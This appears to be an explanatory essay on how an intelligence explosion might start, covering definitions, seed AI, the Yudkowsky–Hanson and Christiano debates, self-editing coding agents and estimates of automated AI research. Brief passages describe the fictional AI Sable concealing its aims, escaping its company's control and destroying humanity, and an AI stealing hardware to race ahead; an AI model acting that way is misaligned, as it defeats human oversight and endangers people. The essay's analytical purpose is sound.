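# How an intelligence explosion would most plausibly begin

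## What an intelligence explosion is and what counts as its start

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems helping to make better AI systems. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time nobody knew how to build the machines it concerned. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and argue from preliminary evidence that automating AI research could set off an explosion. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and universities. Other writers expect an explosion to begin with a single program that rewrites itself, with chip factories or with the economy at large, and some doubt that one will happen at all.

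### How AI systems get better

A present-day AI system is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in a training run, in which computer chips process data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers towards values that give better results. A run at the frontier can take three months or more. To build a better system, a developer can use more chips, better data or a better algorithm. Finding a better algorithm takes experiments, which are mostly trial training runs and use a lot of computing power ("compute"). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the other 90% was experiment compute, which is used to test ideas.

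Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with ten times the chips and ten times the efficiency has a hundred times the effective compute.

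In a feedback loop, a system's output later becomes its input. In the simplest AI loop, an AI system finds a better training algorithm, the developer uses that algorithm to train a better system, and the better system finds the next algorithm. Recursive self-improvement, in its broad sense, is any such loop, whether or not humans still take part. Some writers use the term only when AI does all the work of improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, find the usage so inconsistent that they ask about something narrower, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

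### Three definitions

The usual starting point is the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that once such a machine existed, ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. By "ultraintelligent" Good meant able to far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, and "intelligence explosion" was the name for what would follow, in a passage that MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* reproduces. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI.)

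Good's version has a clear starting point, the day the first ultraintelligent machine begins designing machines. But it doesn't specify a speed, and it sets a high bar for the machine. If thousands of AI systems did all of a company's research brilliantly, but none could match a skilled diplomat or novelist, none would be ultraintelligent. On Good's wording, no explosion would have begun, however fast the company's AI improved.

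Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. If progress ran ten times faster than now, a year's worth would take about five weeks. Any cause can qualify, but quick feedback loops are more likely to meet the definition. A developer can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A loop that depends on new factories would therefore probably be too slow to qualify on its own, at least in its early cycles.

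The definition leaves unclear whether progress must keep accelerating. Suppose that AI takes over a developer's research and the pace of progress rises twentyfold, then stays there. Five years of advances would fit into three months, which would seem to meet the definition even though progress was no longer accelerating. Such a one-time gain is an initial speed-up. Chan and colleagues state in a note that a software-driven explosion, in their sense, also requires self-sustaining acceleration, though the wording of their definition alone does not require it.

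Cunningham and colleagues use the strictest of the three definitions, in which an intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. If capability doubles in one year, then in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No real machine could follow this curve to its end. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and that physical hardware can only run so fast. The definition describes how a model of progress behaves, and it is useful because it gives an exact condition to check.

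The mathematical definition also sets no timescale. If the first doubling took a century and each later one took half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series would still fit into two centuries, and the process would count. A slow feedback loop through the world economy can therefore be an explosion in this sense, but a thousandfold improvement in software that then levels off cannot. People who use Good's definition will look for one extraordinary machine, those who use the definition by pace will look to software, and those who use the mathematical one have no reason to rule out steelworks and power stations. People disagree about how an explosion would begin partly because they use the word for different events. The definition by pace is the most useful for studying how one would begin, because it leaves the cause open and concerns something that people could observe.

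### Starting and sustaining

A feedback loop can run for a long time without speeding anything up. So the first loop to start may not be the one that keeps progress accelerating, and evidence that a loop has started is weak evidence about how far it will go.

Engineers design computer chips with software that itself runs on chips, so each better generation has helped with the next, but decades of this have not produced an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues explain why. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when the technology gets 1% better and the number of researchers stays fixed. If improvements arrive more than 1% faster, growth accelerates. At exactly 1% growth stays steady, and below 1% it fades unless somebody adds researchers. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1%. At half a percent, for example, each doubling of quality would take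 about 40% longer than the last. The chip industry has kept growing by adding more and more research effort from outside this feedback loop.

One reason to expect a stronger feedback loop in AI than in chips is that AI can do the research itself. A better chip gives its designers a better tool, but the designers are still people, and their number grows slowly. A better AI system can be a better researcher, or can run as more researchers on the same hardware. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI does all of the research, efficiency gains at the present pace would expand the automated workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The loop still may not be strong enough for an intelligence explosion, since improvements may also become harder to find.

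AI research in 2026 appears to be in this intermediate condition, with a loop that has started but does not yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI systems, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since early 2025. Even that figure relies on a fourfold productivity boost reported by Anthropic's staff about their own work, which the economists think is very likely too high. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, and they describe the calculation as rough.

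Acceleration can also be real but temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. This could happen if AI is very good at improving one part of the training process but little help with another, which soon limits overall progress. It could also happen if the part that AI improves is already near its limit. Code that runs at 50% of the best possible efficiency, for example, can only get twice as good. A spurt in software might therefore end early, or it might last long enough for AI to speed up chip-making, so that an explosion that started in software continues through hardware.

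The start of an intelligence explosion could therefore be placed at several points. If any AI contribution to AI research counts, the explosion has already started. A stricter definition places the start when AI can make technical improvements equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Developers might still employ humans after that point because of regulation or slowness to change. The strictest definition places the start when the loop becomes strong enough to accelerate without outside help. Chan and colleagues concede that a precise test for an explosion is hard to write. They suggest that governments detect the onset by tracking AI's share of research contributions and the pace at which algorithmic efficiency improves.

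### The candidate beginnings

A seed AI is a single system designed to start the explosion alone by understanding and rewriting itself. Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of a developer's researchers and engineers. It drives the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, producing better AI on the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and chip-making processes. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and more chips. In growth across the whole economy, more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for chips and data that make AI more capable again.

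The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different list in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of the book, lists five routes to an intellect far beyond human level: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, enhancement of biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom was asking how superintelligence might arrive, which is not quite the same as asking how an explosion might begin. But an emulated or enhanced scientist could work on better emulation or enhancement, which would also create a feedback loop.

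Whole brain emulation means copying a brain into a computer by scanning it in enough detail, turning the scans into a model, and running the model on powerful enough hardware. The book's very rough date for all three steps was the middle of this century. The most striking proposal for improving biological brains is iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of genetic selection into one human generation. According to *SRG 4*, the reading group's next instalment, Bostrom thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Brain-computer interfaces looked much less promising, because implants carry health risks and must compete with eyes and ears that already work well.

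Present-day writers seldom start from any of these, and Bostrom's own reasoning helps explain why. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that work on emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude human-like mind. Enhanced humans would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. Enhancement is also slow, since a child born from a selected embryo needs a couple of decades to become a researcher. A survey from around that time asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. At conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% of respondents chose emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors did. By 2026 the literature had reversed the expected order, putting AI before enhancement.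 Chan and colleagues mention brain-computer interfaces only in a note, as something that AI might speed up.

### Five tests

Five questions help to compare the remaining paths.

1. What does AI automate first? Every path needs AI to take over particular jobs. Writing and testing code is one sort of job, and running a chip factory is another.
2. How long does one trip round the loop take? This is the generation time, measured from an improvement to the better system that makes the next one. A short generation time lets a loop start early and turn often, even if each turn achieves little.
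3. How strong is the loop? For software the usual measure is the returns to research, written *r*: the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency gained per doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, the software loop accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below.
4. What could block it? Chan and colleagues name diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. One task that may resist is the exercise of research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.
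5. What does present evidence show? Much of it sits inside a few companies, which publish what they choose. Cunningham and colleagues found no data at all on the share of research spending that AI developers devote to running AI systems as researchers, a number that any estimate of the loop's strength needs.

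## A single system that improves itself

In the oldest account of how an intelligence explosion would begin, one machine designs a better machine, or a better version of itself, and the process repeats. I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later described what such a machine might look like and asked how strong its feedback loop would have to be to cause an explosion. Several AI systems can now change parts of themselves, so the account can be compared with working software.

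### Good's argument

Good's argument fits into one paragraph. With its steps separated, it runs:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and so on, until machines leave human intelligence far behind.

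Step 3 works only if people designed the machine, because then a better designer could improve on their work. People who made an intelligent machine by copying a brain, neuron by neuron, might not know how to make a more intelligent one, and the copy might not know either. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite a condition from the philosopher David Chalmers that avoids this problem, which is that people must build the first machine by an "extendible method", one that can be improved to produce higher levels of intelligence.

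Step 4 depends on the unstated premise that the designer gets better at finding improvements at least as fast as they become harder to find. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if this premise holds. Chalmers calls a version of it the proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the thesis as the claim that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

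Suppose that a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. If every successor also manages 10%, the gains compound without end. But if each gain is half the size of the last, no machine in the series is ever more than about 21% better than the original. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but there is no explosion. J. S. Hall similarly argues that if humans can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably also build one as intelligent as itself, but it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without limit.

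### Seed AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system that would understand and rewrite itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he expected AI to far surpass the human level, perhaps very quickly. Such a system could improve its own design and add hardware, and its transistors would switch far faster than neurons fire.

The system would begin as crude components that programmers had written, but together they would form a complete mind that could use whatever intelligence it had to improve its own parts. At first it might do no more than an optimising compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what it does. Later it would redesign small components for which the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success. Later still it would invent new algorithms, some of which would make it intelligent enough to notice improvements it had previously missed. Yudkowsky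 also proposed giving the system a sense for code, comparable to human vision. He likened human programmers, who lack such a sense, to painters working blind.

In Yudkowsky's account from the early 2000s, a seed AI could not bootstrap itself from an unintelligent core, and human programmers would do almost all the useful work until the system had considerable general intelligence. His claim was therefore about what would happen after people had built an intelligent machine. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on an online forum, reflects a common misunderstanding when it describes a program that probably begins with minimal intelligence and evolves to the human level or beyond over many iterations. Yudkowsky (2006) noted in a mailing-list message that many of his opinions had changed since 2002, so his early account does not necessarily reflect his later views.

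In Yudkowsky's view, a seed AI would be new because it would use its discoveries to improve its own ability to make discoveries. Human knowledge has grown at an accelerating pace because each discovery makes others easier, but human brains have hardly changed in that time. Evolution produced better brains without the process itself improving.

### How strong the loop would have to be

In 2013 Yudkowsky returned to Good's missing premise and treated it as a question about returns on investment, asking how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A burst of neutrons dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above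 1.

Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much growth each cycle produces.

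Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes. In a "fizzle", *k* is below 1, because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work. If tenfold more work yields one extra unit of ability, an AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains 3. With 1,003 units, it then gains 3.001. In "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, as earlier technologies did. In an "explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the gains come quickly. One system then races ahead by rewriting its code or by acquiring, perhaps stealing, far more hardware.

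His case for an explosion relied largely on human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not seem to become exponentially harder to produce. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence is also indirect, because it concerns how hard it is to evolve a brain, whereas a self-improving AI would have to do research. Later researchers have tried to measure the difficulty of research directly by estimating how quickly software gains become harder to find.

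Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is more persuasive on the starting point. He argued that an explosion needs much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human intelligence by trying enormous numbers of variations. A machine less intelligent than a human computer scientist but cleverer than natural selection might therefore start an explosion, if it could test enough ideas and use each success in its next search. Some systems would fall short. Mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice, and running an optimising compiler on itself over and over does not keep improving it. As an upper limit on the intelligence needed, Yudkowsky imagined an AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann that worked faster than any human and on many problems at once. If that AI could not improve on its own design, he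 reasoned, human researchers could not either. His median guess lay between the compiler and this AI.

### Hanson and Christiano

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson expected no single system to get far ahead of the rest. By Yudkowsky's later account, which Hanson had not confirmed, Hanson reasoned that any one AI is tiny beside an economy of billions of people, and that most improvements to it would come from other companies, other AIs and published research. An innovation would also usually be worth more to its owner on the market than in private use. On this view the world economy could still grow fast enough to double in somewhere between a month and a year, but the growth would happen in many places at once.

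Whether a single system pulls ahead depends largely on whether improvements spread between projects. Poorer countries can catch up with richer ones by importing knowledge, but chimpanzees fell ever further behind the ancestors of humans because useful human genes never reached them. Yudkowsky thought AI projects would be more like species than nations, partly because their designs were too different for one project to use another's code. Hanson expected designs to converge. Yudkowsky conceded that open-source chess programs, which had progressed faster by sharing improvements, had moved him some way towards Hanson's view. He still leaned towards expecting a single system to pull ahead, mostly because he thought improvements would bring very high returns. He argued that if a discovery led to superintelligence within five seconds, nobody else would make the same discovery in time.

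The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. Developers will use the mediocre one to speed up progress somewhat, so the world will already have changed when the next system arrives. Christiano accepted that AI would eventually cause runaway growth, but disputed that the growth would begin suddenly, with one system in an otherwise ordinary world. In response to the evolutionary argument, he suggested that human abilities may seem to have appeared abruptly because evolution was not selecting for science or technology, and so left easy gains untouched. AI developers deliberately look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to overlook them.

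Fermi's pile can support either side of this dispute. Its behaviour changed sharply at one point, although the operators were withdrawing a control rod only a few inches at a time, so gradual progress in ability can lead to an abrupt change in outcome. But a pile just short of that point is already a powerful amplifier. If each improvement helps an AI find another one 0.9 times as large, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, so the AI multiplies its human developers' work tenfold before any explosion begins. Christiano's argument is therefore strong if AI gets better at research gradually. It would fail if one missing idea took a system straight from useless to highly capable.

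### Four kinds of self-improvement

Writers on AI use "self-improvement" for at least four activities: editing the program around a model, changing the model's own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training a successor, and learning while working. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the older proposals. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises Yampolskiy's scale, which ranks systems by what their changes achieve. Some programs only alter their code, as a computer virus does to escape detection. Others get better at a task within a fixed method, with diminishing gains. In the strong form, a system gets better at improving itself.

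**Editing the surrounding program.** An AI coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that passes files to the model, runs its commands and manages its attempts. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues let an agent rewrite that program. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for practical software, so the Darwin version runs tests instead. It picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code based on past failures, and tests the result on programming problems. Working variants join the archive, including some that score poorly, because further changes to a weak agent may produce a strong one.

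After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started producing several solutions and choosing among them. The results were worse in a comparison run where the agent that made the edits could not itself improve, which is some evidence of a feedback loop. But the underlying language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next stayed the same throughout.

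*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor system that favoured agents whose descendants did well over agents that did well themselves, since skill at programming tasks had turned out to be an unreliable sign of skill at self-modification. The model again stayed fixed. On a sample of 60 SWE-bench problems, the score rose from 40% to about 57%. The Darwin method reached about 53% from the same start, a difference of two problems, but used more computing time. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) reports that another self-editing agent rose from 17% to 53% on part of SWE-bench but gained little on mathematics and science questions, which the underlying model already answered well. Better tools help a model use the ability it has, so an agent gains little from editing its tools once the model is using most of that ability.

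These results also bear on Hanson's argument. The modified programs from both Gödel machines still helped when the researchers substituted different language models. A competitor could therefore copy such improvements easily, which makes them a poor basis for a lasting lead by one system.

**Changing the weights.** *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them. It then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. The model got 33.5% of answers right after training on the passage alone, and 47% after training on its notes, once it had learned which kinds of notes worked best. The model chose the material, but a standard, human-written training algorithm changed its weights. The model also began to forget earlier passages as it took in more.

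**Training a successor.** Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to code and automatic tests to score them. It found a way to speed up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. One generation of AI thus helped make the next, though people still designed the new model and ran its training. The saving is small, but unlike better tools for a fixed model, it can help produce a model with greater underlying ability.

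**Learning during use.** In *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023), a language model wrote notes on its failed attempts and read them before trying again. It solved 91% of a set of programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without the method. The model's weights did not change, so it learned only in the sense that it had more to read. Such gains tend to end early. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's revisions of its own answers stopped helping after a few rounds. Without outside feedback on what was correct, revision often made the answers worse.

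Zhang and colleagues conclude that no system in use has convincingly reached the strong form on Yampolskiy's scale. That may be slightly harsh on the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents did seem to become better at editing agents. But its improvements depended on tests that people had supplied, and it could not change the part of the system that most influenced its ability.

### Why a neural network cannot simply rewrite itself

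Yudkowsky's early design assumed a system made of components whose purposes it could understand. Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, which is closer to what developers built. This difference leads to the main objection to the single-system account, which is that nobody can look through the weights of a large neural network and see which ones to change to make it a better mathematician. The network can't either, since it doesn't ordinarily receive its own weights as input and could make little use of them if it did.

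Zhang and colleagues formalise a version of this. To modify itself completely, a system needs an adequate description of its own relevant structure, which for a language model includes its weights and how they operate. They find no evidence that present models have access to such a description. They also prove that no general procedure can decide in advance whether a modification will be an improvement. The proof does not rule out good judgement in particular cases, and human engineers, who work under the same limit, deal with it by running experiments.

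An AI would also have to do trial runs and then a full training run. This would produce a successor and leave the original system unchanged. At a large developer, many copies of the AI would do the work on a great many chips, and human staff would probably still be involved. The copies would together be something like a research department, and their progress would depend on how much of an AI developer's work machines can do.

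The objection has limits. Methods for interpreting networks may improve enough to make direct edits useful, and an AI might be unusually good at developing those methods. The need for large experiments may also be specific to today's neural networks.

### A far more efficient algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who draws on neuroscience, relies on the second of these possibilities. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he expects today's language models to stop short of superintelligence and a different kind of algorithm, closer to how the human brain learns, to go further. People mastered farming, mathematics and spaceflight with much the same brains, which suggests to Byrnes that a fairly simple learning method underlies all three. Language models acquire much of their competence by imitating human writing, so they need huge amounts of text and computing power. An algorithm that worked things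 out for itself, as people do, might need little of either.

On this view, a small group could find the algorithm while most of the field was looking elsewhere. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, so there would be little need for an automated workforce and little time to build one. The jump could even come without much self-improvement, because the new algorithm would be good enough without it. The mediocre earlier systems that Christiano predicts would exist, but they would seem too unpromising for anyone to use them much.

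The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts of power, but not that researchers can find the brain's method with a few dozen person-years of work, or that an early version will quickly overtake systems in which companies have invested enormous sums. If language models become good enough at research before people find the new algorithm, the models may find it, and Byrnes's explosion would then begin inside an automated developer.

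The best-known recent story about a single system is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. A fictional company trains an AI called Sable, which conceals its aims, escapes the company's control and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as an illustration of one possible route rather than a forecast, because they think the result of building superintelligence is much easier to predict than the events leading up to it. The story is therefore weak evidence that they think an explosion would most likely begin with one machine. Sable also doesn't rewrite itself at the first opportunity because, like its makers, it faces the risk that a more intelligent successor might not share its aims. It becomes superintelligent only late in the story. The process starts with a company's large training run, and the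 rewriting of source code that defined seed AI has almost no part in it.

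## Automated research inside an AI developer

An AI developer can start the software loop with AI systems that do the jobs its researchers and engineers already do, even if those systems don't understand their own workings. It can hand over those jobs a few at a time.

### From writing code to running projects

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where people from AI companies, government and universities discussed how far AI research could be automated. It describes AI research as a ladder of tasks. The bottom rung is engineering, which includes writing and debugging code and managing large groups of chips. The next rung is conducting experiments, followed by ideation, which means proposing experiments and interpreting the results. The top rung is strategy and leadership, such as choosing research directions and running a whole campaign of experiments. Tasks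 higher up take longer, need more context and experience, and appear harder to automate.

Suppose a developer wants to train its next model with less computing power. At first a researcher thinks of a change to the training method and plans a test, and AI writes the code. Later AI also launches the trial run, restarts it when it crashes and analyses the results. After that the researcher asks only for a method that uses less computing power, and AI decides which experiments to run. Eventually AI manages the project for months and assigns parts of it to other copies of itself, while the researcher reads the reports. Throughout, the company trains new models using improvements that earlier ones helped to find, and each new model takes over its predecessor's work, often before customers can use it.

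Automating the lower rungs may help AI climb the higher ones. An employee of an AI company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to build about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over all of its coding and then builds environments that teach later models research taste and large-scale teamwork. Such training may be difficult, because it can take a long time to learn whether a choice of research direction was right. Progress on the upper rungs is also hard to see. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two, so clear evidence of progress may arrive only shortly before AI can do the whole job.

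In 2023 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this process would begin gradually. She found Good's picture, in which progress leaps once an ultraintelligent machine takes over from human researchers, too all-or-nothing. GPT-4 could not take over AI research, but it could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs, and some researchers were already delegating simple tasks to such models. If that made the next model a little easier to build, that model could take on more and harder tasks, and so help more with building the one after it. This feedback would start well before any single system surpassed people at everything, and Cotra thought it might already have started.

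The argument is convincing about how an intelligence explosion would start, but it doesn't settle how much of the acceleration would come before full automation, which Cotra left open. Her evidence was also anecdotal. One researcher put off coding tasks for six hours when ChatGPT went down, which shows that the researcher liked working with the tool but doesn't measure how much it sped up the research.

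### Counting the automated researchers

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained a model capable of research could therefore use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number of copies rises as models grow. Under a common rule for choosing the size of a model, the computing power needed to run it increases with the square root of the computing power used to train it. A training run 100 times larger would then produce a model that needs ten times as much computing power to run, and the training chips could run ten times as many copies as before.

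Developers also own or rent chips for serving customers. Chan and colleagues use these to estimate how many researchers one company could replace if AI reached expert level. They start from the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which OpenAI could generate in a day. They then divide by the number of tokens that stand for one researcher's working day:

10,000,000,000,000 tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20,000,000 researchers

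The second figure comes from a set of AI research tasks on which models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. They use the bottom of this range for their main claim, that a single developer could run the equivalent of "at least millions" of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

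The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI will use all of its serving capacity for research, leaving none for customers. The weakest step may be converting tokens into working days, because the benchmark figure measures how much the models wrote in eight hours, and a model can write a great deal without accomplishing what a good researcher does in a day.

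An earlier estimate shows how much depends on that step. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that the chips available by 2027 could generate about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumed that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, which gave the equivalent of about 200 million people working day and night, or 100 million if half the chips were reserved for experiments. His token supply is only about two and a half times that of Chan and colleagues, but he counts eight hours of human thought as 48,000 tokens, while they count it as 500,000. Most of the gap between the two results therefore comes from a guess about how many tokens equal a day of research.

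Expert-level work could take much more compute than either figure implies. Forethought considers the possibility that the first expert-level systems will need thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people. If expert work needed a thousand times more tokens than Chan and colleagues assume, their estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 20,000. That is still a large department, but it would use all the company's serving capacity and might not change the pace of research much at first. Forethought also estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that rate, software improvements would make up for a thousandfold difference in five years, or sooner if the AI researchers sped up progress.

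Copies have some advantages over the same number of human researchers. A company can teach one copy about its systems and then duplicate it, whereas every human recruit has to learn separately. It can also run fewer copies at higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a company could replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times faster. This would cut total output by four-fifths but help when each step depends on the one before. However, researchers may duplicate each other's work, and Chan and colleagues point out that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

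Chan and colleagues expect a substantial speed-up because progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were a tenth as numerous or worked a tenth as fast. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but adding researchers need not speed up progress as much as losing them would slow it, since a larger workforce can run short of other resources, such as equipment.

### What partial automation achieves

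Until AI can do all the work, the part left to people limits the pace of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 days of engineering and 20 days of decisions by scientists, with no overlap. If AI does the engineering ten times faster, that part takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, so research moves about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the engineering instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so research could move at most five times faster.

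In general, if AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It implies that giving AI new kinds of work soon matters more than making it faster at the old kinds. If AI is ten times as fast as people, raising the automated share of the work from 80% to 90% makes research 5.3 times faster than it would be without AI. At 80%, even infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times faster. When AI's own working time is negligible, the limit is 2 times at 50% automation, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the gain therefore comes as the last tasks are automated, so research could still speed up abruptly after the gradual start that Cotra describes.

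The calculation assumes the scientists' work still takes 20 days, but the engineers now have less to do and can help. Forethought expects people to concentrate on whatever AI still can't do. If the engineers helped to finish the scientists' work in half the time, the project would take 18 days and the gain would rise from 3.6 to 5.6 times. Their help matters even more in a department that runs many projects at once. If its scientists are already fully occupied, faster engineering only adds to the results waiting for them until some of the engineers learn to do the scientists' work. How much this helps depends on whether several people can share the remaining tasks. Adding people speeds up checking results more than it speeds up choosing a research direction.

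The amount of work may not stay fixed either. Toner and colleagues describe four ways partial automation could develop. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of the work, and each gain in speed helps it overcome the next obstacle, until research runs 10, then 100, then 1,000 times faster. In the second, AI's share also grows, but it finds too few improvements to keep progress accelerating, so capabilities level off. In the third, some tasks can never be automated, so Amdahl's law limits the speedup. In the fourth, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so people remain central to research even while it moves very fast.

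Workshop participants found it hard to say what evidence would decide between these possibilities. If AI does 80% of the work, an optimist about automation will expect it to learn the rest soon. A sceptic will reply that the first 80% consisted of tasks unusually easy to specify and check, so success on them is weak evidence about the others. One useful sign would be whether the new tasks that researchers take on, as AI relieves them of old ones, keep proving hard to automate. If they do, people are likely to stay involved in the research for longer.

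### Three accounts of the speed-up

The essays by Aschenbrenner and by Eth and Davidson, and the *AI 2027* scenario, describe the same mechanism but with different stages and speeds. The table gives the pace of software or algorithmic progress as a multiple of its pace without AI researchers.

| Account | Early speed-up | Later speed-up | When people stop contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 1.5–2 times in 2026/27, then 3 times or more in 2027/28 | 10 times or more in 2028/29 | At full automation |
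| Forethought | Some, with no figure | Roughly 3–6 times on reaching full automation | At full automation, with no date |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 1.5 times in early 2026, 3 times in January 2027, 4 times in March 2027 | 25 times in August 2027, 50 times in September 2027 | Most staff by June 2027, the best researchers a few months later |

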